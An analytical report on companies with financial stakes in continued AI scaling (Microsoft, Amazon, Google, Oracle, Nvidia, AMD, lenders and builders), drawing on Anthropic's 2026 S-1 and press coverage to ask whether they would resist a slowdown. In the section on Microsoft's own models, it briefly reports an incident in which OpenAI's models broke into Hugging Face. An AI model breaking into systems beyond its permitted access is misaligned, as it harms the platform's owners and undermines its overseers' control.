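# Companies with a financial stake in continued AI scaling, and whether they would resist a slowdown

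## The suppliers of frontier AI and the kinds of stake they hold

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent most of their computing power, or "compute", from the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which run data centers full of specialised chips. These cloud companies rely on chipmakers, companies that build data centers, banks and funds that lend money for the work, and electric utilities.

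Scaling means continued growth in the computing power that labs use to train and run their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts worth more than a trillion dollars in total, based on the expectation of a great deal of scaling, and the suppliers have spent and borrowed money because of them. A slowdown, meaning any deliberate decision by a lab or a government that makes frontier AI advance or expand more slowly than it otherwise would, could therefore cost the suppliers money. A supplier's stake is the amount it stands to lose if scaling slows. Large stakes might lead suppliers to oppose a slowdown, but the sums reported in the news carry very different risks, so their total doesn't show how much each supplier would lose.

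### Following a dollar

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. Outsiders can use it to trace Anthropic's money fairly closely. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so tracing its money would mean relying on leaks and forecasts.

A firm that uses Claude to write software typically pays by the token, a small unit of text or code that the model reads or writes. Anthropic therefore gets paid as the firm uses Claude, and the firm can leave whenever it likes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts that freedom with the fixed payments Anthropic owes its own suppliers. Often the firm buys Claude through a cloud account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO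 filing opens the books* (2026), such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue in those six months on compute and infrastructure. At most 15 of those cents went to serving paying customers, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Roughly another 20 cents went to sales, marketing and partner fees, including the cloud companies' cut. A cloud company can thus collect from the same dollar twice, by taking a cut for selling Claude and by charging Anthropic for compute.

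Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both rent computing power to it, which is why critics speak of "circular deals". By mid-2026, however, little of the invested cash had returned to the investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the most striking fact in the accounts. For now, the investors' money mainly backs Anthropic's commitments to future payments. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, Amazon $110 billion through 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The cloud companies collect most of this as rent over the life of the contracts.

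When a cloud company buys chips from Nvidia or AMD, or designs its own with a partner such as Broadcom, the chipmaker normally gets its money around delivery, years before the cloud company recovers the cost by renting the chips out. In July–September 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) together spent about $174 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centers and chips). That total is the sum of figures that *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) compiled from the companies' accounts, and it includes some spending unrelated to AI.

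Among builders, a contractor is usually paid in stages as the work proceeds, while a developer that keeps the building collects no rent until the tenant can move in. The utility sells a grid connection and then bills monthly for electricity once the site is running, but it may have to strengthen its lines and substations long before then. Anthropic has pledged to pay for the grid upgrades that its own data centers need, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), but it has not yet decided what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers.

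Of these suppliers, lenders wait longest to be paid, since they get their money back with interest over years. Some lend to cloud companies or developers, and others lend to companies that exist only to own chips. In a deal called Big Sky, one such chip-owning company borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom backs most of the debt. Anthropic isn't the borrower, but the loan payments come from its rent.

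### Revenue and backlog

Revenue is what a company earns in a given period by delivering goods or services. Backlog is the value of contracts it has signed but not yet delivered on, which companies report as "remaining performance obligations". Suppose a lab signs a five-year, $50 billion contract with a cloud company for a data center that opens next year. At signing, the cloud company's backlog rises by $50 billion and its revenue doesn't change. A year after the data center opens, the company has earned $10 billion in revenue and $40 billion remains in the backlog. Neither figure is profit, and the company has to build the data center before it earns any revenue from the contract.

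A supplier's backlog can be far larger than its current revenue. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had revenue of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and ended the quarter with a backlog of about $578 billion, more than three years of revenue at that pace. Oracle (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $19.3 billion and a backlog of $664 billion, more than eight years of revenue at that pace.

*Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, August 2026) adds up the backlogs of the four big American cloud companies. The right-hand column below updates Evans's figures with Sean's compilation and Oracle's September results.

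| Backlog, $ billion | Evans, August 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 678 | 677 (30 September) |
| Oracle | 638 | 664 (31 August) |
| Google Cloud | 514 | 561 (30 September) |
| AWS | 496 | 578 (30 September) |
| Total | 2,326 | 2,480 |

Microsoft's figure covers everything it sells to businesses, office software included, so the total overstates what customers have ordered in AI computing.

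Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly account for about half or more of the cloud companies' backlog. This estimate is usually traced to a May 2026 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, when the backlog totaled $2 trillion. Disha Mishra of Reuters gave the share as "more than half" and added that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The long extracts in Parekh (2026), *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, contain both "over half" and "around half". The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* gives "roughly half".

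Adding up the individual commitments gives a rough check on the two labs' share of the backlog. Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together made up about half of an AWS backlog of some $460 billion, counting a deal signed in April. OpenAI also accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog and had a $300 billion contract with Oracle. These commitments total about $1.0 trillion. Oracle put its backlog at $638 billion in June, up $85 billion in three months, which implies about $553 billion in the spring. With that figure, the four suppliers' backlogs total $2.0 to $2.1 trillion. This supports "about half", and "more than half" is within the margin of error because the figures have slightly different dates. The backlog has grown by nearly a quarter since the May total used here, and the labs' share may have risen or fallen.

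Backlog also varies in how soon it will become revenue and how firmly customers are committed to it. According to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished in February 2026, Oracle expected to turn only 10% of its backlog into revenue within twelve months, and Microsoft 25%. Reuters reported in September, as IBTimes UK recounts, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. By contrast, Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* describes a contract that runs to May 2029 but that either side can end on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on less than $4 billion at any given time.

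Even a firm contract depends on the customer's ability to pay. In the Bloomberg column, the analyst Brent Thill grants that OpenAI is legally bound, but says "they actually have to do well to pay the bill". Evans thinks this worry is overdone because OpenAI has two million business customers and Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so the labs' promises rest on broad demand. That shows the labs have income, but it doesn't answer Kahn's point, since even a broad set of customers can leave. Financially stronger labs increase the suppliers' stake by making their contracts worth more, but such labs would also be more likely to keep paying through a slowdown.

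### Five kinds of stake

A supplier can depend on the labs through its current revenue, its order backlog, its shares in them, its debts or its own share price, and each kind of dependence needs a different measure.

Current revenue, the share of a supplier's present sales that comes from the labs, is smaller than the backlog figures might suggest. In forecasts that Parekh quotes, OpenAI planned to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026 and Anthropic more than $20 billion. The whole cloud infrastructure market brought in $558 billion in the year to September, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). By those figures, the labs account for roughly an eighth of current cloud revenue, compared with about half of the big cloud companies' signed contracts. The periods don't match exactly and Anthropic's forecast is old, but no plausible correction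 would close a gap that large, so the labs matter to the cloud companies mainly as future customers.

The measure for backlog is the labs' share of a supplier's contracts, corrected for distance, firmness and the customer's ability to pay, as described above.

Equity is the value of a supplier's shares in a lab at the latest valuation. Changes in that value can change the supplier's profit even if its sales don't. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), in *Amazon postQ*, found that Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, most of it from investment. A lower valuation can reverse such gains. For the lab that issues the securities, a higher valuation can produce a loss. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the half-year, and $72.4 billion of that arose mainly because its rising valuation increased the value of notes that investors can swap for shares.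 An equity stake also doesn't necessarily bring control, since the Anthropic shares that Google and Amazon receive carry no vote unless the two companies sell them.

A lender has this kind of stake to the extent that its repayments depend on the labs' money, whoever the borrower is. A bank that lends to a cloud company with large profits from other sources has little stake, no matter how many chips the loan pays for. The holders of Big Sky's debt have a large one, reduced by whatever Broadcom would cover. Convertible notes combine features of debt and equity. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes in June and could draw up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

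Market value is the part of a supplier's share price that depends on expected growth in AI. It doesn't appear on a balance sheet, and can be estimated only roughly from how the share price moves on news about the labs. Alphabet's shares rose about 2% in late trading after the report of Anthropic's $200 billion commitment. Oracle's had fallen 45% since the previous September, when it announced its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. A larger backlog can therefore coincide with a lower share price, at least when investors doubt the customer or dislike the borrowing, though a fall over eight months has many causes.

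The five kinds of stake overlap, so adding them together can count the same hoped-for growth more than once. Anthropic's contract with Google, for example, would count three times, because it adds to Google's backlog, supports Alphabet's share price and, insofar as it lets Anthropic grow, supports the value of Google's shares in Anthropic.

### Scaling, survival and use

Suppliers' stakes also depend on different things. A supplier has a stake in scaling if it loses when labs stop adding computing power, even if the labs prosper with what they have. It has a stake in a lab's survival if it loses when that lab can't pay, and a stake in AI use if it loses when people and firms use less AI, regardless of who made the model or how old it is. A government cap on the size of training runs would hurt suppliers with a stake in scaling but might not affect those with a stake only in AI use.

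According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The share of its suppliers' income from Anthropic that depends on scaling may be smaller, because Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and could move them from training to serving customers. It told investors that customers want more than it can serve. It is hard to judge how long that demand would last in a slowdown, because some of those customers are paying for the newest model and would switch to whichever company released the next one.

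Long compute contracts can make a lab's survival depend on continued growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest priced deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter and, by thezvi's figure, about $67 billion in the third. A contract that Anthropic must pay regardless of use protects the supplier if the lab trains less, but not if the lab stops growing and runs out of money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that buying compute for tenfold yearly growth and getting fivefold would bankrupt the company. A lab would be more likely to run out of money if it slowed down alone, since its rivals would keep improving. By thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will not slow its development alone, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals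 if it failed to get AI to speed up its own research.

Three invented suppliers show how far a headline figure can mislead.

The first supplier has taken $6 billion in advance for three years of computing. Its backlog includes the full $6 billion, just as it would if the lab had paid nothing yet. If the lab gives up training in the second month, the supplier saves on electricity and keeps the money, unless the contract provides for refunds. Its loss is then close to zero despite the large backlog, though it might lose the renewal. Large prepayments do happen. Oracle took in $11.4 billion of them from customers in the three months to August 2026, though this was only about 40% of the $28.5 billion it spent on capital expenditure in the same months.

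Suppose a cloud company owns $80 billion of shares in a lab and also sells a competing model. If only that lab slows down and its shares lose a quarter of their value, the cloud company loses $20 billion on paper. But some of the lab's customers switch to the cloud company's model, so it may gain overall. If a government slows every lab at once, no customers switch, and the cloud company's own model stops improving too. It could reasonably accept the first slowdown and fight the second. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resemble this company to some degree. Anthropic's filing describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

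The third supplier is a builder whose only tenant, a lab, leaves a finished site that has power. If other tenants are waiting, the builder loses a few months' rent and the cost of refitting. Others were waiting in late October 2026, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google all said they could not add capacity as fast as customers signed for it. But the labs account for a large part of that demand. A builder that can easily re-let a site when one lab slows may find no tenant when they all do, so it may have a large stake in scaling even though its stake in any single lab is small.

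### The claim in four premises

The claim that these companies form a bloc against slowing AI can be put as an argument.

1. The suppliers hold large stakes in the labs' continued growth.
2. A slowdown would cost them a substantial part of those stakes.
3. They would see that they share this interest and act on it together.
4. They have the means to stop a lab or a government that chose to slow down.

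If all four are true, a lab or a government that wanted a slowdown would face organised opposition strong enough to prevent it.

The four-step argument is a reconstruction, and the 2026 commentary contains only parts of it. The Information's report, as Parekh quotes it, supports the first premise by saying that the AI boom "still hinges on the plans of two cash-burning startups". The Bloomberg column and Evans disagree about how safe the suppliers' money is, which is relevant to the first two premises. All three consider a lab that fails to pay, but none discusses a deliberate slowdown by a lab or government, or how the suppliers would respond. Anthropic comes closest to the fourth premise in a risk factor that warns investors of possible conflicts of interest, because it relies on a few cloud companies that also invest in it and buy from it. The risk factor does not suggest that those companies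 would force Anthropic to keep scaling.

The backlog figures largely support the first premise but give much weaker support to the second, because a supplier with a prepaid contract or a queue of other tenants can hold a large stake on paper and lose little. A shared loss isn't enough to establish the third premise, since a cloud company with a rival model has a reason to welcome a slowdown that other suppliers would dread. If the third premise fails, part of the argument still holds, because one large supplier acting alone could withhold credit from a lab or lobby a government. The fourth premise would then depend on what that company could do by itself.

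## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as suppliers, shareholders and rivals of the labs

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computing power to the frontier labs, own shares in them and sell models that compete with theirs. Each role gives them an interest in whether a lab slows down, but these interests can conflict. The labs' contracts are also much larger than their current payments, so a supplier can look safe when measured by current payments but badly exposed when measured by contracts.

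### How the ties formed

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud supplier. OpenAI got computing power, and Microsoft got a large customer for its cloud service, Azure, and models to build into its own software. By October 2025 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. OpenAI restructured its for-profit business that month, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), citing TechCrunch, recounts how the exclusive arrangement then began to loosen. An April 2026 agreement lets OpenAI use other cloud suppliers but requires it to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. TechCrunch put that share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. By September 2026 Microsoft's stake had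 fallen to 24%.

Microsoft has also backed OpenAI's main rival. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft has since risen to $44.9 billion.

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* puts its total investment at $13 billion, with an option on another $20 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts it at $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come. Both add up to $33 billion, so Amazon has probably paid a $5 billion instalment that the Mint article still lists as an option. In return, Amazon has an unusually firm contract, under which Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036 or pay the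 difference. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services in November 2025. In February 2026, the two companies expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon (2026) listed a further agreement with OpenAI in its October results but did not give its value.

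Google, which has its own frontier models, has invested in Anthropic since 2023 and supplies it with TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. According to its filings, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, up from $114.5 billion in the first version of the prospectus. It also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity, which Google "and other providers" will deliver from 2028 to 2031. The $200 billion, five-year commitment that the press reported in spring 2026 could be the minimum plus part of this later order.

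Anthropic owes the three companies these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as they deliver the capacity. A cloud company that stopped building for Anthropic therefore could not simply collect the money.

### The labs' share of backlog and revenue

In May 2026, press reports put the labs' share of backlog at 49% for Microsoft, 43% for Google and 51% for Amazon. These figures are roughly consistent with the contracts known at the time. OpenAI's part of Microsoft's backlog plus Anthropic's $30 billion comes to about 50% of the total, and Google's 43% fits if its backlog of about $465 billion included the whole $200 billion.

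The labs' shares of all three backlogs have probably fallen since then, because the backlogs grew faster than the labs' known commitments. AWS's backlog reached $578 billion in September. Anthropic's $110 billion and OpenAI's $138 billion would make up 43% of that, before subtracting what AWS has already delivered or adding OpenAI's latest agreement. At Google Cloud, Anthropic's firm minimum is 22% of the $561 billion backlog, and the reported $200 billion would be 36%. Anthropic's actual share depends on how much of the later TPU order Google counts.

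Microsoft's own statements help narrow down the labs' share of its backlog. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that all of the quarter's backlog growth came from customers outside "frontier model companies". If the labs held 49% of the $627 billion backlog in March, they therefore held at most 45% of the $678 billion backlog in June. Microsoft also said that its backlog without OpenAI had grown 25% in a year. The whole backlog was $368 billion a year earlier, so the part without OpenAI was at most $460 billion in June 2026, and OpenAI held at least 32% of the total.

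It is harder to determine how much of Amazon's and Google's current revenue comes from the labs, but Anthropic's compute spending limits how large its share can be. The revenue per compute dollar reported by Tom's Hardware implies that Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on compute across all suppliers in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to Amazon, it would have been about 13% of AWS's revenue for the quarter, which was about $42 billion.

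| | Backlog, 30 September 2026 | Labs' share of backlog (estimates) | Labs' share of current revenue | Stake in the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 32–45% (June) | OpenAI: 11% of company revenue, up to 16% of cloud revenue | 24% of OpenAI; a smaller stake in Anthropic |
| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion | about 43% | Anthropic: below 13% of AWS revenue; no figure for OpenAI | 14.6% of Anthropic, worth $161 billion; also invests in OpenAI |
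| Google Cloud | $561 billion | 22–36%, Anthropic only | Anthropic: probably below 20% of Google Cloud revenue | 13.4% of Anthropic, worth $147 billion |

The two Anthropic stakes are valued at $83 a share, the price Anthropic set when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if it converted all its notes, but an ownership cap prevents this for now (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

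### Microsoft's two percentages

Nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from outside the frontier labs, which could be used to argue that a slowdown would do the company little harm. But OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog at the end of 2025, or some $281 billion, which could support the argument that Microsoft would fight a slowdown.

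The labs' share of revenue is roughly what Microsoft would lose at first if they stopped paying. OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion that year, about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue. Losing it would hurt Microsoft's growth but would not endanger the company. The labs' share of Azure revenue alone would be larger than their share of "cloud revenue", which also includes the business version of Microsoft's office software.

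Those revenue figures cover past periods, however, and OpenAI's payments are rising quickly. In the September quarter Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, compared with an average of $6 billion a quarter in the previous year. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past business. A slowdown that began in 2028 would affect a much larger share of Microsoft's revenue than one that began in 2026.

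The backlog share shows how much of Microsoft's contracted future revenue depends on OpenAI, but it overstates what Microsoft would lose in most kinds of slowdown. If Microsoft never had to supply the capacity, it would avoid part of the cost of earning that $281 billion. A pause in training also would not by itself release OpenAI from the contract. Microsoft would lose the money if OpenAI couldn't pay, or if Microsoft agreed to easier terms to keep OpenAI solvent.

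Neither percentage shows how much Microsoft has already spent on capacity meant for OpenAI, or how quickly it could rent that capacity to others. OpenAI is paying Microsoft at a rate of $40 billion a year. Some of that is revenue sharing, but this example treats it all as rent. If the payments stopped and Microsoft found other tenants for three quarters of the capacity at the same price, it would lose $10 billion a year, or 3% of last year's revenue. If it found none, it would lose the full $40 billion a year and still have to pay for the chips.

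Microsoft's backlog grew by $51 billion in the June quarter, entirely because of customers other than the labs, which suggests that there is other demand for its computing capacity. In the next quarter the backlog stopped growing and new bookings fell 12% from a year earlier. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) treats this as a warning. The fall looks less alarming because, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, bookings in that earlier quarter had more than doubled. Microsoft also expected to turn about 30% of its June backlog into revenue within a year, or roughly $50 billion a quarter. It therefore had to sign about that much new business to keep the backlog level, though the total doesn't show how much of that business came from the labs.

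### Gains on lab shares

Amazon gained $62.9 billion on its private holdings between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic, and Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its holding. Lichtenberg calculates that the two companies had invested about $51 billion by the time of the share sale and had a paper gain of about $260 billion.

Microsoft's accounts look different. It booked a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the June quarter, but for OpenAI it mainly records its share of the company's profits and losses, so a higher OpenAI valuation doesn't automatically raise Microsoft's profit. In the September quarter the OpenAI investment added only $207 million to Microsoft's profit, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier.

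These gains can make a company's profit a poor guide to its dependence on the labs. Amazon's operating income rose by more than 60% in the third quarter of 2026, but its net income fell slightly, mainly because the year-earlier quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on shares in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* attributes that loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX, so it does not indicate trouble at Anthropic.

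Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic are worth large sums but make up a modest share of each company's value. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives market values of $2.79 trillion for Amazon and $3.49 trillion for Alphabet in mid-November. At the offer price, the Anthropic shares come to about 6% of Amazon's value and 4% of Alphabet's. If those shares became worthless, the loss would be noticeable to shareholders, but both companies would easily survive.

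### When a supplier is also a shareholder and a rival

As suppliers, the three companies want the labs to buy more computing power. As shareholders, they want the labs to become more valuable, which usually requires growth but could also come from spending less on training. As rivals, they may gain when a lab pauses and its customers look for alternatives. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into their deals with the labs as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, told Axios that the deals create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

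If Anthropic alone paused, Google could gain more as a rival than it lost as a shareholder. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so a $100 billion fall in Anthropic's value would cut the value of Google's stake by $13.4 billion. Google would still gain overall if customers leaving Anthropic for Gemini, Google's own family of models, added more than that to Google's value, or about a seventh of what Anthropic lost. By the same rough calculation, Microsoft would need to capture about a quarter of OpenAI's loss, and somewhat more to offset any loss from its share of OpenAI's revenue. The calculation leaves out orders for computing power beyond the contracted minimums, which a paused lab might not place. It also assumes that customers leave, and few might do so during a short pause.

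If Anthropic or OpenAI paused alone, Amazon would gain mainly as a reseller. It has its own models, called Nova, but its Bedrock service sells access to many companies' models, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 series. A firm that switched from Claude to GPT-6 inside Bedrock would remain Amazon's customer. Microsoft sells both labs' models too. Since Amazon and Microsoft also invest in both labs, a pause by one lab would partly move business from one of their holdings to the other. Google has no comparable stake in OpenAI, but it has the strongest in-house model of the three companies.

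These gains depend on one lab pausing alone. A rule that stopped new training everywhere would also stop Google from training new Gemini models, and would leave the three companies with only the losses.

Amazon's investment terms reward Anthropic for scaling, while Google's reward it for revenue. Amazon pays its remaining $15 billion to Anthropic in $5 billion instalments, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a set level of computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic stopped adding capacity but kept selling its existing models, it could miss Amazon's milestones and still meet Google's targets. Neither sum would be decisive soon, since Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share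 sale.

### Own models, own chips and other customers

Microsoft has gone furthest in telling customers that they need not depend on one lab. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July that "every model is substitutable" in its system. He gave the example of an incident that month in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* quotes him as warning that "if a given model goes away then you can't be left high and dry". By Microsoft's own comparison, its small coding model matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at much lower cost, but it still offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for harder tasks. If a lab paused, Microsoft could probably keep its everyday products running but would struggle to match the best models.

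Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 鲍's Chinese account of Amazon's October call with investors. If Jassy is right, Amazon will depend less on any one lab, but it will still need some companies to keep training such models.

The companies' own chips mainly reduce their dependence on Nvidia, and designing a chip around a few large users can make a company more dependent on those users. Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon's Rainier campus exists to train and run Anthropic's models. Anthropic is also a very large customer for Google's TPUs, and Microsoft's Maia 200 chip runs OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own. Selling the chips to more customers would reduce the companies' dependence on the labs. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside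 its own cloud by the end of 2027. Alphabet already sells whole TPU systems, and cited those sales as one reason Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter.

Other customers reduce Microsoft's and Amazon's dependence on the labs. Excluding OpenAI, Microsoft's bookings grew 18% in the June quarter. Amazon's new cloud agreements include Salesforce, Verizon and Novo, which would need computing power even if nobody trained another frontier model. Amazon's agreements also include Meta, which builds large models and might have to cut back under a rule that covered every developer.

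### Could other customers replace the labs?

If other customers could quickly take over the labs' capacity, the backlog figures would be a poor guide to losses. Jassy said in October that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). In the summer he had told investors that Amazon could not meet the year's demand even with $220 billion of capital spending. Microsoft expects Azure to grow by 49% to 50% in the December quarter (Martin, *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*).

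Jassy expects AWS to grow by at least 40% in each of the next two years, which would add about $177 billion to its current annualized revenue of $184 billion. The two labs' known minimum commitments to AWS average less than $30 billion a year over their terms. Most of the expected growth must therefore come from other customers or from the labs buying more than they have promised. Amazon hasn't said how much it expects from each, but relying on extra purchases by the labs would make it more dependent on scaling.

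The queue for capacity is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes the labs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within the next twelve months, nearly all for compute. That is almost four times the annual rate of its first-half spending. Other suppliers will receive part of this money, but the labs' demand is rising much faster than the cloud companies' overall sales.

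Some of the clouds' other customers come to them for the labs' products. Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, or nearly $15 billion, came through the three companies' marketplaces. If Anthropic only paused training, these customers could keep using the existing Claude models, and their use would take up some of the capacity that training had used. If Anthropic failed, the clouds would have to move these customers to another model or lose their business.

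If a lab gave up computing capacity, the time needed to find new customers for it would matter more to Amazon and Google than to Microsoft, because both are spending more cash than they bring in. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. Microsoft's free cash flow was $18.6 billion in the same quarter. All three could probably rent out much of the capacity one lab gave up, since demand exceeds supply and the other lab would want some of it. If both labs stopped growing at once, the companies would be offering hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of capacity to customers who have so far bought it in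 smaller amounts, and prices would probably have to fall.

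## Nvidia and AMD as chipmakers that finance their customers

Much of what the cloud companies spend on data centers goes to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Nvidia normally gets its money around delivery, but it now also invests in labs, guarantees leases and promises to pay for computing capacity that its customers can't rent out. Its smaller rival AMD has instead given OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares for almost nothing. These arrangements help the labs buy more chips, and they tie the chipmakers financially to the labs long after delivery.

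### How lab demand reaches Nvidia

Nvidia first sold graphics chips for computer games, and these chips later turned out to suit the calculations that train AI models. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of its revenue, in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was more than double the $51.2 billion Nvidia (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

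Few companies can afford purchases on this scale. The industry measures data centers by the power they use, and one gigawatt would supply about 750,000 American homes. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that a gigawatt was worth about $18 billion in sales to Nvidia two chip generations ago and $40 billion with the current generation, Vera Rubin (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

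Large cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center sales in the October quarter. The other $47.5 billion, or 44%, came from industrial firms, other businesses and "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips and usually buy them with borrowed money. Estrada (2026) presents this breadth as a rebuttal to the claim that AI is a bubble. But the companies that buy the chips may not be the ones using them. Kress, Nvidia's CFO, said that neoclouds had grown partly because large cloud companies were renting extra capacity from them, so some of the chips neoclouds buy serve the large cloud companies' customers, including the AI labs.

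Nvidia's figures on individual customers have a similar limitation. The company distinguishes direct customers, which buy from it, from indirect customers, which buy its products through someone else. One direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026. Direct customers include server manufacturers, which may each build for several cloud companies at once. If OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft, and Microsoft orders the servers from a manufacturer, Nvidia's direct sale is to the manufacturer, so the direct-customer figures don't show OpenAI's demand.

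More recent customer figures depend on Nvidia's filing for the October quarter. Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline because of problems with its internal financial controls (Combs, *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*, 2026). The company said that these problems had not caused errors in its earlier accounts and that it would file within the permitted extension (Inquisitr, *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%*, 2026). Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive in mid-November, and Kress filled in until the board reinstated Huang on 22 November (Observer, *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO*, 2026).

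Kress expected the labs that Nvidia supports financially to provide roughly a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year, which is the best available clue to the labs' share. If Nvidia meets its forecasts, that quarter will be about $185 billion of $740 billion in revenue. Kress's wording covers only the labs that Nvidia supports, although Fortune (2026) reported the figure as the share of AI labs in general. She also may not have counted chips that the supported labs rent through cloud companies, so the labs' full share is probably higher.

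### How vendor financing works

Vendor financing is when a seller invests in its own customer, lends it money or provides a guarantee for it. Huang estimates that building one gigawatt of capacity for a lab would cost about $60 billion in total, of which $40 billion would go to Nvidia.

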